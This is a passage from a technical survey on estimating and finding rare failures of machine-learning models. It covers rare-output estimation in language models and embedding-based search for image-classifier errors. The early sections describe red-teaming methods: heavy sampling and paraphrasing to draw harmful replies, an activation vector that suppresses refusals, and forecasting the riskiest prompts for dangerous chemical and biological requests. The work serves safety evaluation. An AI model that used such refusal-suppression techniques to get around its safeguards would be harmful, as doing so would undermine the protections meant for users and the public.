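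Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of deployment simulation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) already applies it to benchmarks that models have nearly solved, using early failures to choose where to sample next. For models that get 0.01% to 0.1% of questions wrong, it reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimated rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, plain random sampling would need about 100 million questions to be as precise. But that error rate is still a thousand times as high as one in 10 million.

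### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs so rare that a tester may never see one. They gave three tiny language models random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token next. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each of eight kinds. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

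Some of the methods used importance sampling, following gradients towards inputs that favoured the target token, much as a prompt optimizer does, and then correcting for the biased sampling. Others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. The better of these recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token.

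Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but extrapolation could still work where searching for inputs is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Nobody could realistically find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

The searches also did worse than the main scores suggest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

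Parulekar and Liu's method moves through the model's activations in stages, each closer to the target token. It beat extrapolation on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer overestimates.

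### Rare replies to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a failure can also be a rare reply to a prompt that the model normally handles well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

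Sampling this heavily also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%.

To avoid generating 10,000 replies per request, Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires the model's weights.

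They also found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly 0.02% of the time, but 45% of the time with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A search that tries only one wording can therefore miss a failure that is common with another.

Importance sampling can be badly wrong without warning if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The unsafe version fails in the first way 10% of the time, but in the second only once in 100,000 tries. With 1,000 samples, 99% of estimates will include only the first kind and be about half the true rate. In the other 1%, a failure of the second kind will appear and be weighted so heavily that the estimate is about 50 times too high. The estimates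 are right on average, but almost every tester would get a stable-looking number that is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to reduce this problem by training the unsafe version to fail more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested this method on GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters, using events whose probabilities they could check independently. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16. At least for these simple events, that is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

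*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme 10%, a random prompt has about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a reply as extreme as those left after three rounds. Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to estimate how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models produce extremely long replies. But they built the prompts from random points in another model's embedding space, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often such replies occur in deployment.

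### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In their 2025 work on forecasting, Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a specified unwanted output. They then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it. The line relates log *n* to

−log(−log *Q*(*n*))

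where *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will succeed 1% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 will succeed 10% of the time.

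Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using generated prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

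Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption. The ten highest values can also vary a lot between test sets.

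Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own risk estimates, using 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They split the paraphrases at random, so the smaller set would have contained other wordings of nearly every request in the larger one.

A forecast of this kind can indicate that some prompt will probably cause a known kind of failure, but it can't identify the prompt or reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought to measure. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization has different weaknesses. It can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and it can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input.

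### What a corpus leaves out

All the calculations for random samples assume that the corpus contains the failure. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not bring out failures that arise from a model's new abilities. If users have never been able to give a model control of their email, sampling past conversations won't show what happens when they do. Reweighting can't help, because it only changes how often existing conversations appear in the sample.

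Image corpora have a similar problem with rare scenes. If a scene appears in one web image in a billion, a corpus of 5.5 billion images contains about five examples. Even a tester who finds all five has fewer than the eight or ten failures that AdaVision's user study required. A minimum like this makes sense for finding systematic failures, since five images are weak evidence of a pattern, but it excludes isolated failures and systematic ones that are scarce in the corpus.

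### Does a generator add anything to its training data?

A generator can produce as many pictures of a rare scene as the tester wants, but it learned what the scene looks like only from its training data. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the generator adds anything useful to that data. They fine-tuned image classifiers on pictures from Stable Diffusion and compared them with classifiers fine-tuned on real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the dataset Stable Diffusion was trained on. The classifiers fine-tuned on real images did as well or better on every task. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to visual artifacts in the generated pictures and partly to errors in details that mattered for the task.

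Generators newer than Stable Diffusion have not solved the problem. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They had each one make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on those pictures alone, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was just the name of the class, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they followed prompts better.

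One reason is that the newer generators' pictures were less varied, often showing the object in the middle of the frame against a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety as the share of real photographs that had a generated picture nearby in CLIP's embedding space. Detailed prompts increased this share and improved the training data, but a language model wrote those prompts by describing real photographs one at a time. Fine textures remained poor even with these prompts.

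A search that samples freely from a generator can miss failures because the images are too alike. If the prompt "a photo of a Persian cat" yields a thousand similar portraits, the search will miss the cats in snow, as Wiles and colleagues' search did. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on real photographs recognized the generated pictures fairly easily, so free sampling may produce few failures of any kind.

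But training a classifier and searching for its failures have different data requirements. Training data should resemble the real world in its variety and proportions, because the classifier learns from all of it. A search needs only a valid input on which the model errs, so it can discard thousands of uninformative pictures. Each failure it finds also reveals how the tested model responds, which is information that neither the corpus nor the generator contains.

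This matters most for combinations that a corpus lacks, such as the banana in an abandoned building. A generator that has learned about the two separately can often combine them, and newer generators' ability to follow prompts helps. Geng and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle how useful this is, because their real images came from a corpus that had suitable examples for each task.

A search can also optimize its pictures against the tested model, whereas Geng and colleagues did not design their synthetic training images this way. The best evidence that optimization helps is DASH's discovery of the bath bombs, which appeared only when the search used it. The generator added no new photographs, but it helped the search find existing ones on which the model fails.

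The artifacts and wrong details that Geng and colleagues found can make a generated picture an invalid test, so retrieving real examples of a scene is safer when the corpus has enough of them. Generation is more useful for combinations the corpus lacks and for suggesting what to retrieve.

Running both kinds of search on the same model could also give a rough estimate of the total number of failures, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose mining finds 100 groups of failures, synthesis finds 80, and 20 groups appear in both. Synthesis then found 20% of the mined groups. If it found the same share of all groups, there are about 400, and the two searches together found 160 of them, or 40%. The real total would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the easiest failures, and some failures may be out of reach of either.

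## How far do the results depend on the embedding used for search?

A photograph that fools a model can be in the corpus and still never reach the tester, because the encoder (the network that computes the embeddings) places it far from every query. The choice of encoder can affect a search at five points:

- The query is itself an embedding. AdaVision blends a phrase with a few marked images, and anything CLIP leaves out of their embeddings has no effect on which images come back.
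- The index stores one ready-made embedding per image, so a tester who wants a different encoder has to process the whole corpus again.
- Duplicate removal relies on a similarity threshold, which AdaVision applies to CLIP embeddings.
- Clustering determines which failures count as one group. DASH uses DreamSim for this, and Clio uses embeddings of written summaries.
- The oracle is sometimes an embedding too. MultiMon, a tool that looks for sentences CLIP confuses, uses a second encoder to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning.

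Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in photograph A, where snow covers part of it. The corpus contains two other photographs of stop signs, and two encoders embed all three as follows:

| Photograph | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: snowy sign on a city street | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B: clean sign on a city street | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C: snowy sign on a country road | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

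Every vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product. With encoder 1, A has a similarity of 0.8 to B and 0.6 to C, so the search fetches B. The detector finds the clean sign, and the failure looks isolated. With encoder 2, the two similarities swap, the search fetches C, and the detector fails again. The corpus and detector are the same in both cases, but only the tester using encoder 2 learns that snow is the problem.

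### How many sets of results can one encoder return?

There is also a mathematical limit on what any single encoder can do. Suppose a corpus has *n* items, and each item and each query is a vector of length 1 with *d* numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large *d* must be if every possible set of *k* items is to be the top *k* results for some query. They also required each item in the set to score at least 2γ higher than any item outside it. Their answer is

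*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* items.

The proof uses a ball-packing argument. Take two different sets, with item *i* only in the first and item *j* only in the second. The first set's query must score *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the second set's query must do the reverse, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. By volume, that ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them, and there must be one for every set.

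For a billion items, sets of 100 and a required gap γ of 0.1, the bound is 713 dimensions. A common version of CLIP has 512. The bound depends heavily on the gap, and drops to 371 when γ is 0.01. With no required gap, about 2*k* dimensions are always enough, however large the corpus, but the scores would need unlimited precision.

Failure searches can partly avoid the theorem's limit, because they don't need to return every conceivable set of images and can pool the results of thousands of queries. Any single image is also reachable in principle, because a query identical to its embedding would return it first, though that query is hard to find. The limit matters more when a tester uses one query to fetch a whole group of images, for example to measure how often a model fails on images that match a description.

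Trained encoders perform far below the limit that geometry sets. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two texts are correct. The correct answers cover nearly every possible pair drawn from the same 46 texts. Six leading encoders, each using one vector per text, put between 3.3% and 18.9% of the correct texts in their top 100. BM25, a decades-old word-matching method, reached 93.6%.

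A shortage of dimensions can explain at most part of these search failures. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to represent every pairing of 46 items. The encoders had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, yet on a smaller version of the test with only 46 texts, the best of them ranked 54% of the correct texts in the top two. Training an encoder on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 texts at once instead of comparing embeddings, answered every query correctly. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) likewise treats geometric capacity as only an upper limit on what a trained encoder achieves.

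One remedy is to store several vectors per item, for example one per word, and match each part of the query separately. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some retrieval tasks a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while a set of vectors of moderate total size is enough. On LIMIT, a multi-vector method in *No More K-means* (2026) put 78.6% of the correct texts in the top five and 98.1% in the top 100. The single-vector encoders in the same comparison each put less than 5% in the top five. But storing many vectors for each of billions of images would make an already large index several times larger.

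BM25's success suggests that testers could supplement CLIP with a keyword search of the captions that usually accompany web images, which would take less computation. Keyword search would miss different images from those CLIP misses, but it depends on the caption and the query using the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by about 89%, compared with 39% for one of the encoders.

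### Searching five million nature photographs

LIMIT is artificial and consists only of text. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) tested how well encoders find real photographs from a written description. Its 250 queries, such as "alligator lizards mating", came from ecologists, other specialists and the scientific literature. Annotators looked for all the matches among five million iNaturalist photographs and found about 33,000.

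The main score is mean average precision, out of 100. It is higher when more of an encoder's top 50 results are matches and when those matches rank earlier. The largest of OpenAI's original CLIP models in the test scored 14.4. A larger CLIP model, trained on better-filtered data, scored 33.3, and the best SigLIP model scored 34.2. Changing the encoder more than doubled the score on the same photographs. These results are from 2024, and newer encoders may well do better.

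A stronger model can reorder the search results, but only those the encoder has already retrieved. GPT-4o raised the score from 33.3 to 43.7 by reordering the top 100 photographs for each query. Even a perfect reordering would have reached only 65.6, because many matches were not in the top 100.

Queries with scientific terms were harder. One was "axanthism in a green frog", a mutation that makes the frog look blue. An encoder that doesn't represent the term well may return photographs of ordinary green frogs. A tester who ran a classifier on them could wrongly conclude that the classifier handles the mutation. AdaVision's users can mark such images as off-topic, but only if they know what an axanthic frog looks like.

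A specialist encoder can do worse than a general one. BioCLIP, trained mainly on images labelled with species names, scored 5.0, about half the score of OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. It was narrowly the best at reordering results for queries about particular species, but it did badly on most other kinds of query. The same is probably true of medical images, where an encoder trained to recognize diseases might be poor at finding X-rays with a chest drain.

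The benchmark itself depends on an embedding. Where species labels could not narrow the search, annotators checked only the top results from one CLIP model, continuing until at least 100 in a row were wrong. If that model ranked a matching photograph too low for annotators to reach, the benchmark does not count it as a match, and another encoder gets no credit for finding it. Vendrow and colleagues kept only queries for which they were confident they had found nearly all the matches, but the remaining gaps would still favour encoders that resemble CLIP.

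INQUIRE measures searches that start from text, but DASH-OPT and the later steps of AdaVision use images in their queries. An encoder that represents the word "axanthism" poorly might still give similar embeddings to two images of blue frogs.

### Differences that CLIP misses

If an encoder gives two different inputs nearly the same embedding, a search has no way to aim for one and avoid the other. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built MultiMon to find such pairs of sentences:

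1. The program embeds every sentence in a corpus with CLIP's text encoder and again with DistilRoBERTa, a separate language model.
2. It looks for pairs that are very similar according to CLIP but have a DistilRoBERTa similarity below 0.7.
3. GPT-4 reads the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and describes the kinds of difference that CLIP misses.
4. GPT-4 writes new pairs for each description, and the program counts how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

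MultiMon found 33,922 pairs in SNLI, a collection of sentences for testing logical inference, and 2,131,440 pairs in COCO's captions. These totals are large partly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the corpus size. The pairs it found make up about 3 in every million possible pairs for SNLI and 11 in every million for COCO.

GPT-4 identified 14 kinds of difference in these pairs, including negation, number, spatial arrangement and who does what to whom. One pair was "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". For 12 of the 14 kinds, at least half of the new pairs also had a high CLIP similarity. Without the mined pairs, the language models named only two of the 14 kinds.

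Suppose a VLM miscounts cups only when there are many. A tester who searches a CLIP index for "a table with many cups" will get images of tables with cups, but the word "many" may have little effect on which images come back. The tester might have to look through hundreds of images with only a few cups to find the failure.

MultiMon's list is incomplete for a similar reason. The program discards a pair of sentences if DistilRoBERTa also gives them similar embeddings. Tong and colleagues set the similarity threshold low to exclude pairs that mean the same thing, and acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above it.

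### Embeddings inside generators and filters

Synthesis has this problem too, because an image generator has to encode its prompt. Tong and colleagues gave 100 of MultiMon's new pairs to Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. For 80% of the pairs, at least one of the two pictures did not match its sentence, compared with about 20% for pairs that GPT-4 wrote without CLIP's confusions as a guide. When asked for a wind turbine at rest, a video generator showed it turning. These generators date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones follow prompts better.

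This can hide a failure when the failure rate on one prompt is compared with the rate on another, as Wiles and colleagues did. If the generator draws much the same pictures for "a fly on a flower" and "a fly next to a flower", the classifier will fail equally often on both, even if the fly's position greatly affects the failure rate on real photographs.

DASH-OPT partly bypasses the text encoder by adjusting the encoded prompt directly, but it then uses CLIP to search for matching photographs. If the optimized picture differs from an ordinary one in a way that barely changes its CLIP embedding, the search will return ordinary photographs, and the tester may mistake a real failure for an artefact of the generator.

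Filters can make similar mistakes. Many tools reword a question and keep the versions closest in meaning to the original. If they measure closeness with an embedding that handles negation badly, they may treat "Is there a dog?" and "Is there no dog?" as paraphrases, although the right answers are opposite. VLTest's similarity filters also let through some variants whose right answer has changed, which is one reason it needs a separate oracle.

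The question-writing method has the opposite risk, because its reward for variety may be low for a question that differs from an earlier one only in a small but important word.

### When the tested model and the index share an encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) extends the idea to images. Its researchers looked for pairs of photographs with similar CLIP embeddings but different embeddings from DINOv2, which learns from images without text. They inspected each pair by hand, wrote a question about the visible difference, and gave a VLM credit only if it answered correctly for both photographs. All the models they tested did poorly, including GPT-4V. Most open VLMs at the time used an unmodified CLIP encoder as their visual component.

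When a VLM uses CLIP as its image encoder, searching for its failures in a CLIP index has one advantage. Once the tester has found a photograph that fools the VLM, the photograph's nearest neighbours in the index are images that the VLM's encoder represents similarly, so they are good candidates for the same mistake.

However, the shared encoder makes the pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* much harder to find. Suppose a dog faces left in one photograph and right in the other, and the VLM answers "left" to both. If the tester has already tested the first photograph, and the two have a CLIP similarity above 0.9, AdaVision's duplicate filter may drop the second, which is the one the VLM gets wrong. A filter that used DINOv2 would be more likely to keep it.

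The overlap is rarely complete. A VLM usually uses a grid of features from inside the encoder, which can contain details missing from the single embedding in the index. Developers may also retrain the encoder with the rest of the VLM. Even so, a tester who knows that the model contains CLIP has good reason to use a different encoder for at least one of retrieval, duplicate removal and clustering.

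### Which embedding groups errors best?

The most direct comparisons of encoders come from methods that sort a model's known errors into groups. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one group on which the model was known to do badly. Some of these groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others broke a correlation that the model could have learned to rely on, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs.

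Domino's clustering searches for groups of examples with similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept this step fixed and changed only the encoder. They took the ten images assigned most strongly to a discovered group and measured what share belonged to the known group.

On natural images with simulated model errors, CLIP scored 0.57. This was 9 points more than BiT, an encoder trained on labelled images without text, and 23 points more than a network with random weights. On natural images with real trained models, CLIP and BiT did equally well, although the paper presents embeddings that combine images and text as a consistent improvement.

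For chest X-rays with simulated errors, an encoder trained on X-rays and their written reports scored 0.77, while BiT scored 0.70. For recordings of brain activity, an encoder trained with written reports scored 0.70, and one trained without them scored 0.53. Specialized training data may explain part of both gains, since the better X-ray encoder differed from BiT in its training images as well as its use of text.

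Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tried three encoders with a different grouping method, which links each image to its ten nearest neighbours and then looks for images that have a high error and many links to one another. A group's compactness is how many of an image's ten neighbours are also in the group, averaged over the group's images. The table shows the results for a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph has blond hair.

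| Encoder | Accuracy on the group found, blond | Compactness, blond | Accuracy on the group found, not blond | Compactness, not blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |

The classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4% on blond people and 98.2% on the others, so all three encoders led to groups with far more errors than average. But they could be three different groups. Yu and colleagues do not report how many images the groups share, and compactness can't show whether the groups are the same because it is computed from an embedding.

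The grouping method may matter about as much as the encoder. When both used CLIP embeddings, Yu and colleagues' method scored 9 to 11 points higher than Domino on Domino's own measure. Small differences in set-up also matter. For rare groups in natural images, Yu and colleagues report a score of 0.53 for Domino, compared with 0.40 in a 2023 comparison on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues used only the 886 publicly available cases and the worst group in each, which may explain some of the gap. A difference of a few points between encoders in different papers therefore means very little.

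### The tested model's own view of its errors

A tester can also use the tested model itself as the encoder, by taking its internal activations as the embedding, as SNAFUE does.

Using a classifier's own activations to group its errors has a drawback. A classifier that mistakes lemon tea for consommé may give the picture activations close to those of real consommé, so the group mixes errors with correct answers. A classifier may also discard details that didn't help it in training, and its errors may share those details. In experiments with trained models on natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the model's own activations scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP or BiT. The gap was much smaller for groups involving a misleading correlation, which makes sense because a model that relies on a misleading cue, such as a chest drain, has to represent it.

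Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, found a better way to use the tested model. They start from the influence of a training example on a test example, which is an estimate of how much the error on the test example would change if the developer removed the training example and retrained the model. They then compute a list of 100 numbers, μ, for every example, such that

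influence of *a* on *b* ≈ μ(*a*) · μ(*b*)

Test examples with similar lists owe their errors to similar training data, so clustering the lists groups errors that probably have the same cause.

If the calculation uses only the model's last layer, and leaves out a correction for how the training loss curves, the similarity of two test examples comes down to

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × (*x* · *x*′)

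Here *x* is the example's activations, *y* the right answer and *p* the predicted probabilities. Two examples are similar if the model represents them in the same way and is wrong in the same way.

On natural images with trained models, this method scored higher than Domino with CLIP for rare groups (0.65 vs. 0.40), correlations (0.55 vs. 0.45) and wrong labels (0.67 vs. 0.60). It did worse in only one of nine comparisons, on wrong labels in recordings of brain activity. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of simple synthetic pictures, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%, but 15% of the groups it reported were false, compared with 7% for Domino.

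The method replaces both Domino's encoder and its clustering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. But when Wang and colleagues tried two other clustering methods on SpotCheck, they still found 89% and 92% of the weaknesses, which suggests that the embedding accounts for much of the gain there.

One of their examples shows a connection between errors that an independent encoder could miss. When grouping an ImageNet classifier's errors, the method put vine snakes and analogue clocks together. The training images that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. CLIP would probably place snakes and clocks far apart, because people see little in common between them, and a tester would then see two unrelated problems.

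Influence embeddings are impractical for searching the web because they require the model's gradients, some of its training data and a correct label for every image, and the tester would have to recompute them for each new model. A CLIP index works for any model, including models available only through a public interface. A developer can combine the two by mining with an independent encoder such as CLIP, then using influence embeddings to group the few thousand failures it finds.

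### Repeating the search with a second encoder

A study could measure how much its results depend on the embedding by repeating the search with a second encoder, keeping the starting queries, the oracle and the number of images tested the same. If the first run finds 100 groups of failures and the second finds 90, with 60 in common, then both runs found 60 of the 130 distinct groups, or 46%.

That percentage needs a baseline from two runs with the same encoder, because many searches involve random choices. AdaVision, for example, draws the weights for its queries at random. If the same-encoder runs agree on only 50% of groups, changing the encoder made little difference, but if they agree on 90%, it made a large one.

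The tester also needs a way to match groups that doesn't rely on either encoder. Two runs can find the same weakness through entirely different photographs, so counting shared images would understate the agreement. A better method is to have people describe each group and decide which descriptions match, then test the model on new photographs that fit each description.

Embedding billions of images again takes a lot of compute, but a random sample of ten million would be enough to compare encoders on common objects. Using the second encoder only to re-sort CLIP's top results would take even less compute, but it would not fix the main problem, which is that CLIP leaves relevant images out of those results. Much of the loss occurs before re-sorting, as the ceiling of 65.6 on INQUIRE shows.

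Tong and colleagues partly tested this by running MultiMon again with the text encoder T5 instead of CLIP. This run found eight kinds of failure. They report that two of these, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, did not occur with CLIP, but differences in time are also on their list of CLIP's 14 failures, so perhaps only one was new. CLIP was also the model under test, so the rerun partly reflects how T5 differs from CLIP as a model. In a separate test, about 70% of 27 prompts found with CLIP also produced wrong pictures in a generator that uses T5. The share was similar for DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public.

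*Domino* scored each encoder against known groups, which shows how accurate each one is but not whether they find the same groups. Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision's failures on photographs from Google Image Search instead of their CLIP index, and the failures persisted. But people had found all 30 topics with CLIP's help, so the test could not reveal any that CLIP had missed.
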